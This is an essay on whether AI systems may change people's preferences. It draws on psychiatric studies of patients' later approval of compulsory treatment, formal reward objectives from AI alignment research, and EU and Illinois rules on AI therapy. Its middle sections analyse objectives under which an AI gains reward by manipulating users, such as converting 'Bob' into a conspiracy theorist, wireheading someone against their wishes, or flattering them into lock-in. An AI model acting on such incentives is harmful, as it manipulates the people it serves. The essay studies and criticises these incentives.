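In *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006), the philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would remove all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These are easier to get than a good marriage, so he would be more satisfied over his lifetime if he took the pill.

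In some ways the pill is a harder case than the electrode. It wouldn't make him blissful or give him false beliefs. He would still remember Sam, reason as well as before and complain about a dull sermon. If asked whether he was glad he had taken it, he would sincerely say yes.

But he would also be glad if he refused, because he would still have Sam and the mountain bike. His future approval therefore gives him no reason to prefer either choice. A severely depressed woman deciding about treatment, however, will probably be glad she had it if it works, and may well not be glad if she goes without. That is one reason to take her approval more seriously than his. But her approval would also favor the electrode, since she would probably be glad of that too and miserable without it.

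Someone might reply that nobody can compare two lives with such different desires. This implies that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake, which is also what Arneson writes. Anyone who has watched a friend lose interest in his own children would find that hard to accept.

### What patients say after compulsory treatment

Nobody can make Arneson's pill, but psychiatrists do treat people against their will, and researchers have asked those patients about it later. In 1975 the American psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed what he called the "thank you" theory. Doctors could override a refusal if illness had left the patient unable to decide and treatment was likely to help, since the patient would later thank them. Stone's test was whether a reasonable person that ill would give up some freedom, in that particular hospital, for the results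 it usually achieved, so it did not depend on whether the patient actually thanked the doctors.

Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 people within two days of their arrival at one of two American psychiatric hospitals, and interviewed 270 of them again some weeks after discharge. Of 64 who had said on arrival that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52 per cent) now thought they had needed it. Only 9 of 198 people had changed their minds in the other direction. But 61 per cent of the patients who had denied needing hospital and whom doctors had committed anyway still denied it.

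The patients who came to accept that they had needed hospital weren't noticeably grateful. On average, patients reported as much coercion as they had on arrival, and they felt no better about how they had got there. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* found a similar gap in South Africa, where two thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little more than a third were pleased about it.

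The lack of gratitude makes the change of mind more believable. Gardner and colleagues had wondered whether people gave more favorable answers simply because they were at home and in better spirits. If so, their answers about the pressure on them and the fairness of the process should also have become more favorable, but they didn't. Someone with a pleasure electrode would probably fail this check, because she would be pleased with everything, including the operation and the surgeon. A man who had taken Arneson's pill would pass, since the pill changes what he wants without making him easier to please about everything else.

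In *Patients’ views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues asked involuntary patients in 11 European countries to rate, from 0 to 10, how right it had been to admit them. After one month 55 per cent gave a score above 5, and after three months 63 per cent did. The three-month figure ranged from 46 to 86 per cent by country. Patients in Slovakia were among the most approving and those in England among the least, even after the researchers allowed for differences in diagnosis and symptoms.

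Hospital is unlikely to have helped nearly twice as many people in one country as in another. Laws and the way staff treat patients differ, and people in some places may just give higher ratings, so approval depends on more than whether the treatment helped. The method of treatment matters too, though perhaps less than one might expect. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, 57.7 per cent of patients whom staff had medicated by force approved of their admission after three months, compared with 64.6 per cent of the others.

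Approval can also fall over time. In the English part of this research, about half of patients approved after three months and 40 per cent after a year.

### Who is missing, and who feels free to disagree

These percentages leave out many patients. Priebe and colleagues interviewed only half of the eligible patients and lost almost a third of those by three months, so the 63 per cent is based on about a third of those eligible. If everyone missing had disapproved, the true figure would be about 22 per cent, and if everyone missing had approved, it would be about 87 per cent. Neither extreme is likely. Participants resembled non-participants on the few characteristics the researchers could compare, but the researchers could not compare the two groups' opinions. In the English study, researchers interviewed only 396 of 1,570 eligible patients a year later.

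Some patients are also still in hospital when a researcher asks whether they approve of their treatment, and they may think that the right answer will get them out sooner. In *Exploring the initial experience of hospitalisation to an acute psychiatric ward*, one patient feared that refusal would mean months on the ward and a forced injection, so they chose to "swallow the tablet and bite me tongue". On a ward chart, this patient would look like someone who had come to accept treatment.

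Consent given beforehand has the same weakness. *Satisfaction and Perceived Coercion in Voluntary Hospitalisations* discusses the "coercive shadow", in which patients agree to voluntary admission because they expect a compulsory order if they refuse. *Coercion in psychiatric care*, a review, reports that about a third of people who have electroconvulsive therapy, which induces a brief seizure to treat severe illness, feel coerced into it. Many who were under no legal compulsion still felt they hadn't freely agreed.

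An AI can't detain anyone, but a woman who talks to one every evening may not want to tell it that it has made her life worse, especially if she fears losing access to the AI.

### Was the person able to decide?

Consent beforehand and approval afterwards seem to count for more when they come from someone able to make the decision. Lawyers and doctors call this ability decision-making capacity. *Unreasonable reasons* sets out the test in the Mental Capacity Act, which covers England and Wales. A person lacks capacity if a mental impairment makes them unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The test applies to one decision at one time, so a man may lack capacity to decide about his medication in March and have it in April. It concerns how he reaches the decision, not whether the decision is wise.

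Owen, David and colleagues (2009), in *Retrospective views of psychiatric in-patients regaining mental capacity*, used mental capacity to test Stone's theory. They assessed 200 people newly admitted to a London psychiatric hospital and found that 115 lacked capacity to decide about their main treatment. About a month later, or at discharge if that came sooner, they interviewed 94 of the 115 again. Of the 35 who had regained capacity, 29 (83 per cent) said that the right decisions had been taken on their behalf. Of the 49 who hadn't regained it but could answer the question, 20 (41 per cent) said the same. Whether doctors had used legal powers to admit the patients made no clear difference to their answers.

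The sample was only 35 people, so the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 93 per cent. The 29 who approved were only a quarter of the original 115, because most of the 115 had either dropped out or not regained capacity after a month.

The way assessors judge capacity raises another problem. Owen and colleagues used an interview that examines understanding, reasoning, expressing a choice, and appreciation, which is roughly the ability to see that the information applies to oneself. A later comparison, Owen (2013), found that among people who understood the information well, appreciation mattered more to capacity in psychiatric patients, and reasoning mattered more in medical ones. A man who still insists he was never ill will tend to do badly on appreciation, so an assessor may conclude that he hasn't regained capacity. The group judged to have regained it will then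 contain more people who agree with their doctors. Owen's team assessed capacity before asking for patients' views, so the answers couldn't influence the assessment, but this doesn't remove the overlap between appreciation and agreeing with one's doctors.

Recovery probably helps people see that they needed treatment. But an AI that counted disapproval as evidence of incapacity, and ignored disapproval from anyone it judged incapable, could never learn that it had made a mistake.

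Depression can distort a decision even when the person understands the facts. Suppose a severely depressed woman hears that about half of patients respond to an antidepressant. She can repeat the figure, but she refuses the drug because she is certain she will be in the other half. Her reasoning is sound, but her certainty may come from the illness. Another woman might say the same thing because three antidepressants have already not worked for her. A doctor has to ask where the certainty came from to tell the two cases apart.

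Hopelessness can also make people agree too easily. When Gardner and colleagues interviewed patients on arrival, those with mood disorders, most of them depressed, were much more likely than others to say they needed to be in hospital. The researchers guessed that these patients were in pain and wanted help, which is a good reason to accept it. But a depressed patient may also agree because she doesn't care what happens to her. If a doctor offered her Arneson's pill, she might take it readily. Giving up her husband and friends would not feel like a loss, because she can no longer feel what they mean to her. If the doctor treated her depression first, she might well refuse.

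### When does approval count as evidence?

Approval might be better evidence if it met some further conditions. The table shows how four cases would probably do.

| Condition | CBT | SSRI | Pleasure electrode | Arneson's pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person approved beforehand as well | Usually | Usually | Yes, for a volunteer | Not Arneson, but perhaps someone else |
| Approval survives stopping the treatment | Usually | Often, unless the illness returns | Doubtful | There is nothing to stop |
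| The person knows what happened and can cite reasons other than the new feeling | Yes | Often | Knows, but has few other reasons | Yes |
| Other people see the same gains | Often | Often | Perhaps not | His family sees a loss |

Requiring approval beforehand protects Arneson, who doesn't want the pill, but it would disregard the 33 Americans who didn't think they needed hospital and later decided they had. Wertheimer, a philosopher whom Gardner and colleagues quote, argues that if a reasonable number of patients come to approve, it may have been right not to give too much weight to their earlier refusals. He doesn't think later approval cancels the coercion. It is unclear what number is reasonable. At Gardner's rate of 52 per cent, treating 100 unwilling people would leave 48 who objected before and after.

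For most purposes an AI should probably accept the stricter requirement and leave the exceptions to courts and doctors, or to patients who have signed a self-binding directive. But the requirement doesn't stop people who volunteer, and a man with a dull job and no close friends might gladly take the pill.

Stopping the treatment is a useful check on an electrode, since doctors can switch off the current and ask the patient about it a week later. Asking whether she wants it back would not distinguish Kramer's patient Tess, who felt unlike herself without Prozac, from Portenoy's patient, who kept demanding the dial that controlled her electrode, or from depressed people with implants who ask for a little more current. It would be better to ask whether she is glad of how she spent the time with the current on.

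The check works badly for SSRIs. A woman who stops taking one and relapses may say that the drug never helped, because nothing seems to have helped when she is depressed. Taking her off a drug that works to find out whether her approval is sincere would be cruel. With Arneson's pill there is nothing to switch off. Even if an antidote restored the user's old desires, he would then be horrified by what he had done, and we would have two sincere but conflicting verdicts from the same man, much as Mr M.'s doctors had.

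Asking people why they approve separates the cases better. Tom can say that he talks to his workmates again. A woman on an SSRI might say that she can follow a conversation and looks forward to her daughter's visits. The person with the electrode can say only that it feels wonderful. A man who doesn't know that his wife has been putting a drug in his tea can't give informed approval, however cheerful he is.

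People may also need to know what they were like before treatment, since they may remember little of that time. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, asked nine patients with schizophrenia in Copenhagen how they would react to someone in the condition their own notes described. The question is useful because a judgement about a stranger depends less on how the patient feels about the hospital.

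A demand for reasons doesn't rule out Arneson's pill, because the man who has taken it has plenty of them. He goes to a sermon every evening and thinks the sermons are excellent. We could exclude his reasons by counting only those that the person would have recognised beforehand. Tom would have recognised his, but Arneson wouldn't. But that standard also rejects good changes. After therapy, a woman who grew up believing that good wives don't complain might leave a miserable marriage for reasons she would once have found shocking.

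Other people can notice what the patient can't, and Sam would be the first to say that something had gone wrong. But their judgement isn't independent of the patient's. Priebe and colleagues found that patients who lived with others were more likely to approve of their admission, and suggest that talking it over at home may have made them see it more favourably. In the English study, however, patients who lived alone were more likely to approve. Observers also have their own interests and prejudices. The boss of the man on the blunting drug may think he has improved a great deal, and Heath thought the same of B-19. If a man lives alone, nobody may notice that he has changed.

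So the friendless volunteer for Arneson's pill meets every condition that applies to him. Hedonists would see nothing wrong with his choice, and some other people would say it is his to make. Anyone who thinks he has lost something needs a view about what is worth wanting, because nothing he says will reveal the loss.

The endorsement rule has a further problem for an AI, which has to predict whether the person will approve before it acts. Around half to two thirds of compulsory patients come to think that hospital was right, and many of them still resent it. People with a well-placed electrode might approve almost unanimously. An AI that chose whatever people were most likely to endorse, or that learned from their final judgements, would therefore favour the electrode.

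Objections are more useful than approval for telling the two apart. An AI that stopped when people objected, and didn't count their gladness as success, would have listened to Portenoy's patient when she begged for limits. But it would sometimes stop too early, as with a manic man who objects to anything that slows him down, and it would never stop for the man who took the pill, because he doesn't object.

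## Do formal rules against changing people's preferences permit therapy?

The man who has taken Arneson's pill can't tell an AI whether the pill harmed him, because it changed the standards he judges by. Some AI researchers have described this problem mathematically and proposed rules that a machine could follow exactly. Therapy is a hard test for such rules, because most people who see a therapist hope to change how they think, feel or act.

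### Scores from a person who changes

Engineers often train an AI by scoring its actions and having it look for the ones with the highest total score. The scoring formula is called a reward function, and most methods assume that it stays the same. Carroll and colleagues built a model in which it can change. They write the score as R_θ(s, a, s′), where a is the AI's action, and s and s′ are the situation before and after it. The θ stands for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they judge the AI, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the situation and θ, and a change in θ changes every later score.

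Tom may therefore give the same conversation different scores when he is most miserable and six months later. An instruction to get the highest score is then ambiguous until the designer decides how to count the two scores. The paper compares eight ways to decide, which it calls objectives.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What it permits | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Changing people against their wishes, if they are pleased enough afterwards | Changes that later scores don't make up for |
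| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | Any change that leaves the person approving | What the person at the end would reject |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | What they first wanted, even if they come to hate it | Help they would value only later |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | What that person would want, which may include harmful influence | Help that only someone changed by the AI would value |
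| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | Pleasing people as they are | Any alteration, good or bad |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Whatever pleases at once, such as clickbait | Discomfort now for the sake of later benefit |
| Privileged reward | The person in one state that the designer considers right | What they would want in that state | What they would not want in that state |
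| Unambiguous desirability | The person in every state they could reach | Plans that score at least as well as doing nothing in all those states | Plans that score worse than doing nothing in any of them |

Several of these objectives are precise versions of rules for treatment. Final reward is the endorsement rule, and the natural shifts and constrained objectives are two forms of the no-shift rule. Initial reward is closest to the consent rule, although a person's initial preferences are not the same as informed agreement. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, resembles final reward. This may be one reason chatbots flatter people.

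### Charlie's chatbot

Initial reward, which judges an AI only by a person's first preferences, can lead it to reinforce unhealthy thinking, even though it looks safe because the AI seems to have no reason to change those preferences. The paper illustrates this with Charlie, an imaginary user of a therapy chatbot. The developers learn what Charlie likes, then train the chatbot in simulated conversations to score well by those preferences. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them by himself.

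Tom could have the same problem. In the week he failed his exam, he might have preferred a chatbot that agreed he was worthless to one that asked him about Dave. The developers could ask him again every few months which he prefers, but by then he might be so used to agreement that he would ask for more of it. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

An AI that maximizes initial reward can also push people far from where they started. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would not enjoy it. The AI urges him to become one. He hates being a poet and scores it at −10 for every step, but the AI keeps urging him because it counts only the scores given by his original preferences.

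### The same numbers in two stories

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing. If it does nothing, Bob goes back to being his old self. He gives these scores for each step:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

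Over three steps, an AI that does nothing earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 in real-time reward. An AI that shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 at the first, when Bob still has his original preferences, and 100 at each of the next two, for a total of 100. Converting him therefore earns more real-time reward than leaving him alone. Over two steps it would earn less, because the AI would get 0 for converting him and 20 for leaving him alone.

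The final reward objective favours conversion even more strongly, because the converted Bob would give each of the three steps a score of 100. Unambiguous desirability forbids conversion, because the old Bob would score it at −300, compared with 30 for staying as he is. The initial, natural shifts, constrained and myopic reward objectives also leave him unconverted.

The paper gives a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges while she is tired but appreciates them once she has energy. Many people who would protect Bob would want the trainer to nudge Diana, though it might also be right to leave her in peace.

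Carroll and colleagues don't discuss a patient who refuses treatment, but the numbers from their Bob example can describe one. Suppose a severely depressed man scores being left alone at 10 and being treated at −100. Once he is better, he scores treatment at 100 and being left alone at −100, and he relapses whenever treatment stops. The totals are then the same as Bob's. Objectives that favor turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist also favor treating this man against his will, and objectives that protect Bob leave this man depressed. Privileged reward can protect Bob and treat this man, but only if the designer already knows to use Bob's original preferences and the patient's preferences after recovery.

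So even if each story has a right answer, no rule can find it from these numbers alone. One objection is that the numbers are unrealistic. If Bob dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would give conversion a much lower score when he had many years ahead of him. But the converted Bob could raise his own scores too, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this escalation would never end.

A better objection is that the scores leave out relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories are mostly false and that the depressed man is ill. The paper accepts that a complete description might settle such cases, but doubts that anyone could get every relevant fact into the scores. The truth rule and the illness rule each rely on a fact of this kind, which is a reason to keep something like them, despite their faults, rather than rely on scores alone.

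### When both selves agree

Unambiguous desirability permits some treatment. In a made-up example that is not from the paper, a depressed man is deciding whether to have therapy, looking three months ahead. Therapy would take up the first month, which he scores at −2 because of the time and effort, and he would be well for the other two. He scores each well month at 3 and each month of untreated depression at 0. He gives the same scores when he is ill and when he has recovered.

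Treatment then scores −2 + 3 + 3 = 4, and doing nothing scores 0. Both selves prefer treatment, so the test permits it. Starting at once is also the best plan, because waiting a month would score 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. Myopic reward would still rule out treatment, because it counts only the first month, when treatment scores −2 and doing nothing scores 0. The constrained objective would rule it out too if recovery counted as a change in his cognitive state.

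Agreement like this is probably common. Tom booked his own appointment, and many patients want treatment beforehand and are glad of it later. But depression can prevent it. Suppose the man can't imagine that being well would feel much better, and scores each well month at only 0.5. By his standards, treatment then scores −2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −1, so the test forbids it, even though his recovered self would still score it at 4.

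The designer could have the AI look further ahead, say ten months. Nine well months at 0.5 make 4.5. Subtracting what the man loses during therapy leaves 2.5, so the test would permit treatment. Whether he gets help thus depends on the number of months the designer chose, which has nothing to do with him. Looking further ahead would not help the patient with Bob's numbers, because his ill self objects to every step.

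Unambiguous desirability does forbid one case that looks very like wireheading. The paper describes someone who gives the AI a reward of 5 for leaving them alone and 0 for acting on them. After the AI acts, the person scores everything 20 points higher, so leaving them alone earns 25 and acting again earns 20. In both states the person would rather the AI left them alone. Yet over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15 in real-time reward, while acting twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward would therefore favour putting them in the happier state, against their wishes both before and after the change.

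The test protects people from changes that one of their selves opposes, but a contented wirehead may have no such self. If a woman wants an electrode implanted and is delighted with it afterwards, the test would not forbid the operation unless she could also reach a state in which she would regret it.

### No credit for a better mood

An alternative is to take away the AI's incentive to influence people. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write down what state it should be in and deliberate interference can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The designer gives the AI credit only for the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part, and doesn't try to score that part itself.

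In the simplest example, an AI controls a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. The designer of the safer AI treats the person's position as delicate, so the AI calculates what each action would earn as if the person were still on the path. On that assumption the short path earns nothing, so the AI takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the AI takes the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate part of the situation but has no incentive to cause them.

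The paper does not apply this to therapy, so what follows is an inference. If the designer treats a patient's beliefs and mood as delicate, an AI considering therapy for the depressed man calculates as if his mood would stay as it is. It counts the 2 points lost to therapy and none of the relief, so therapy scores −2 against 0 for doing nothing. CBT fails for the same reason, because it helps Tom by changing what he believes and how he feels, and the AI gets no credit for those effects.

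Such an AI could still find Tom a course on the wiring regulations, and it could book Ruth's train once someone else had helped her with her fear. It would gain nothing by flattering a lonely man into contentment or by recommending an electrode for the bliss it gives. This is very strong protection against wireheading, but it rules out therapy on the same grounds.

If the designer treated only a patient's values as delicate, and not their mood, the AI would again get credit for relief. But it would also get credit for relief that came from false comfort or a pleasure electrode, so the designer would need other rules against those.

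The protection also depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that accidental side effects are unlikely to do harm. They tested their method on simulated recommendation software whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. People in distress may be less stable in this sense than most, so a lonely man, for example, could come to depend on an AI that had no incentive to make him dependent.

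### A limit on how far and how fast

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think it is implausible to expect AI systems not to influence what people want. They propose limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with a baseline such as what would have happened without the system. At first sight, CBT fits within this limit because it usually works gradually over months.

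Suppose Tom's wish to give up his trade stands at 90 out of 100 after the exam and would stay there without help. CBT lowers it by 10 points a week for five weeks, and it then stays at 40. Each week, the formula adds the gap between Tom's score and the baseline of 90 to a running total. The first five gaps are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, which add up to 150. Each later week adds another 50, so the total after a year is 2,500. A chatbot that frightened him into a 50-point change that wore off within a week would add only 50. A fixed limit on this total therefore counts a lasting recovery as far more influence than a brief manipulation.

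Kanwal and Tran also describe a limit on speed, but as written it restricts the size of the gap at any one time. If the limit were 30, the AI would have to stop helping Tom when his wish to quit reached 60. A true speed limit would restrict the change from one week to the next. That would permit CBT at 10 points a week, and would have stopped the electrode that made a woman behave as if in love with two of her neurologists. But it could rule out ketamine for a suicidal patient, whose wish to die might fade within a day, and it would do little about a chatbot that changed someone by one point a week for two years.

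The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the limit. If a man is drinking more every year, a limit measured from what would happen without the AI keeps the AI from helping him much. Kanwal and Tran admit that this baseline is inadequate for addiction, and say that intervening may be necessary to preserve a person's agency. For education, they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. By analogy, the baseline for therapy could be a good therapist, so an AI that helped Tom about as much as his therapist would differ little from the baseline. But someone would have to decide who counts as a good therapist, and the experts could be wrong, as with the illness rule.

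Two of their other proposals fit CBT better. One is that a system should not worsen people's factual errors, at least where those errors shape their preferences, and may help correct them where the evidence is reliable. This helps with a difficulty in the model of Carroll and colleagues. They think a change in belief should not usually count as a change in preference, but say that current methods for learning what people want can't easily separate the two. If Tom wants to quit because he wrongly thinks nobody passes on a second attempt, correcting him is permissible even if he then no longer wants to quit.

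The other rule is that a system should not set a person's short-term wants against their deeper commitments. Ruth wants to avoid trains, but she also wants to be a sister who turns up. Therapy may increase that conflict for a few frightening weeks and then reduce it. Arneson's pill would remove conflict more thoroughly, because a man who wants only television and sermons has few desires that could conflict.

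### Who steers the change?

Another approach is to judge a change by how it happens, rather than by its size or final score. Nora Ammann, who works on philosophy and AI, argues that a change in someone's values is more legitimate the more it leaves them able to direct it, and in particular to correct its course if they don't like where it is taking them.

CBT does well by this standard. Tom can reject his therapist's suggestions or stop going, and he learns a method of questioning that he can apply to his therapist's ideas as well as his own. Portenoy's patient did badly by it, because she could see what using her dial was doing to her and still couldn't leave it alone. The standard is harder to apply to a severely depressed man, who may have little power to correct anything. Treatment could restore that power even if he had refused it, but he couldn't correct the course of an injection that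 staff had forced on him. The power to correct course may not protect the owner of the implant that never switches off, because she might never want to change course.

Ammann also warns that an AI can do harm by blocking legitimate changes. Charlie's chatbot does this when it encourages thoughts he was about to question. The constrained objective can block them too, by keeping the AI from improving on the way a person would have developed alone. If Tom would have gone on feeling worthless for ten years, an AI that left his preferences alone would have greatly influenced his life by withholding help.

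People also have preferences about how their own preferences change. Tom might be happy for evidence to change his mind about his worth, but not want anything to make him stop caring about his work. Carroll and colleagues say that their model can't represent such preferences directly, because people in it score the AI's actions but not changes from one state to another. They suggest that scoring those changes too might better capture people's autonomy.

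This would distinguish Bob from at least some patients who refuse treatment. Bob would object to becoming a conspiracy theorist by any route. A man who has recovered from depression before might want treatment if it returns, and could say so in a self-binding directive. An AI could follow the directive without deciding whether to trust his well self or his depressed self on everything, because it would need only his view of this one change.

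These preferences can change too. An AI that talked to Charlie every day could gradually persuade him that he was the sort of person who likes to be changed. It is safer to record what people want before the AI has had much chance to influence them, but a woman who has been depressed since she was fifteen may never have had a good year in which to do this. If she says now that she would rather not become someone else, the wish may be her own or part of the illness.

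## Do current laws and AI systems leave room for therapy?

Formal rules against wireheading exist mainly in research papers, but lawmakers and AI companies have already written plain-language rules about influence. They had to decide which kinds of influence to forbid before anyone had settled which version of a person should judge that influence.

### Europe's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has banned harmful manipulation since February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says an AI system breaks this ban only if it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, and that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, which work below the level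 of awareness, and Parliament's amendments led to the wider wording. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even to a company that didn't intend to manipulate anyone.

Most talking therapy is clearly outside the ban. If a chatbot asks Tom whether Dave is worthless too, he can see the question and answer it however he likes. Charlie's chatbot, which encourages his unhealthy thinking, is a closer case. A court might find that the chatbot had harmed him, but the ban would apply only if the court also decided that agreeing with someone is a manipulative technique.

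EU legislators wanted to protect treatments that might work partly outside a patient's awareness. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) quotes the draft that Parliament adopted in June 2023, which had an exception in Article 5 itself. The exception covered only subliminal techniques used for "approved therapeutical purposes" with the patient's specific informed consent.

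The final Act has a looser exception and puts it in a recital, which has less legal force than an article. Under *Recital 29*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the ban should not affect lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, that follow medical standards. The exception covers every kind of technique and no longer requires an approved purpose. Explicit consent is now an example of a medical standard rather than a separate requirement.

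Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in a European law's preamble that give the reasons for the law. Courts use them to work out the purpose of unclear provisions, but Lexploria's *Case C-162/97* reports a 1998 ruling that a preamble has no binding force and can't justify departing from the law's provisions. A clinic therefore couldn't use Recital 29 to defend a system that plainly met every condition in Article 5.

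This matters less than it seems to, because a treatment that isn't likely to cause significant harm doesn't meet the conditions and so needs no exception. Only a harmful treatment would need one, and medical standards would usually forbid that treatment.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which aren't binding either, give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from bad habits such as smoking. The Commission considers it outside the ban because the discomfort of giving up is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The example doesn't mention consent, but the guidelines make explicit consent a condition for using subliminal techniques to treat mental illness. Read literally, they would require a company to get a woman's consent before using hidden cues to treat her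 depression, but not before using them to put her off cigarettes. Other European law, such as data protection, might still require consent in the smoking case.

The smoking chatbot breaks the reasons rule and probably the consent rule, but it is not banned, because the ban depends mainly on harm. The law therefore leaves room for therapy, but also for some forms of wireheading. The recital describes harm mainly as damage to health or finances, so a healthy, solvent man whom a chatbot keeps content with flattery may not count as harmed under the law.

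The recital handles cruder cases better. It mentions that brain-machine interfaces could make manipulation easier. It also covers techniques that people know about but can't control or resist, which fairly describes the dial that Portenoy's patient couldn't leave alone. And it counts harm that builds up over time, so a company couldn't defend itself by pointing out that each conversation was harmless.

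Franklin and colleagues raised two objections to the draft that still apply in part. First, the ban covers behaviour but not preferences, so a system might gradually change what people want for years before anything it did counted under the ban. Second, the draft defined "therapeutic" so poorly that a company might have escaped the ban by putting the word in its terms of service. The final wording prevents this by requiring treatment to be lawful and to meet medical standards. But there are few settled standards for therapy by chatbot, and in 2023 only Belgium and Germany had national schemes for assessing therapeutic software. Franklin and colleagues wanted a licensing system, which would have made the exception for therapy much more trustworthy.

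### Illinois puts a person in between

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, prohibits offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, regardless of the therapy's effects. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a statement that the law will also protect the jobs of the state's therapists.

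In Illinois, a licensed therapist may use AI for bills, records and appointments, and to draft treatment plans that she reviews and approves. She may not let it detect emotions or mental states, or engage in any "therapeutic communication" with clients, which includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. European law nearly reverses the rule on detecting emotions, since it forbids AI to infer them at work and in schools but makes an exception for medical reasons.

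Suppose Ruth, who is afraid of trains, has a therapist in Chicago. An AI could draft a list of journeys for her to attempt, starting with one stop and then four, and the therapist could approve it. But if Ruth panicked at the second stop, the clinic's AI couldn't send her a message suggesting that she let her heart race without checking her pulse. Illinois law requires her consent for AI to record or transcribe her sessions, but it doesn't allow AI to treat her even if she consents.

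Ruth could still ask a general chatbot on her phone, however. The Illinois law applies to services that provide or advertise therapy, and it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Its definition of therapeutic communication covers only clinical and professional settings. A company that sells a general chatbot could probably argue that it isn't offering therapy, though a court might disagree if the chatbot regularly acted like a therapist. If the company is right, Ruth can use a chatbot that nobody monitors, even though the law keeps her from using an AI that her therapist monitors.

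This is a serious drawback, because people already use general chatbots for mental health support. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly a quarter of American adults had done so.

The law firm Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) compares the Illinois law with recent efforts in Utah and Colorado. Utah's 2025 law is considerably more permissive than Illinois's. It allows mental health chatbots but requires companies to disclose that users are talking to a machine, and it restricts what companies can do with users' data. Nevada's law, passed the same year, is closer to Illinois's.

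At the national level, the FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat a disease, but leaves most low-risk "general wellness" products alone. When it consulted a panel of outside advisers about mental health devices built on generative AI in November 2025, it had not yet authorised any. This is nearly the opposite of the illness rule, because a company that says its chatbot treats depression has to satisfy the regulator, while one that says its chatbot makes people feel more positive may not have to. Regulating medical claims more strictly makes sense, since a false promise to treat depression can keep someone from proper care, but it also leaves products that aim at good feeling with the least supervision.

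### What AI therapy achieves with people watching

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College designed for therapy. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 200 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use it for four weeks or to wait. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, describe the improvement among Therabot users as substantial. Participants also rated their relationship with the chatbot about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

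The comparison with a waiting list will have exaggerated the chatbot's benefit, as it does for CBT. Participants had no human therapist in the trial, so their ratings don't show that they would have preferred the chatbot to a person. Staff read the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed at risk of suicide or when Therabot had given an inappropriate reply. The trial is therefore evidence for a chatbot supervised by clinicians, an arrangement Illinois forbids, but not for a chatbot used without supervision.

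An earlier trial, published in 2017, found that people who used Woebot, a chatbot that delivered CBT, had fewer symptoms of depression after two weeks. Woebot followed a structured programme. Newer systems can reply to anything, which makes them more useful to someone with an unusual problem but harder to check in advance.

Beikzadeh and colleagues studied what happens if developers train a therapy chatbot to give patients what they want. They surveyed 335 people who had experienced mental health problems, and 62.7 per cent ranked empathy first among the qualities of a good therapist. The researchers then trained one version of a language model for empathy alone and another for both empathy and safety. They asked these and other versions 600 questions, and an AI system playing 50 different patients chose the better of each pair of answers.

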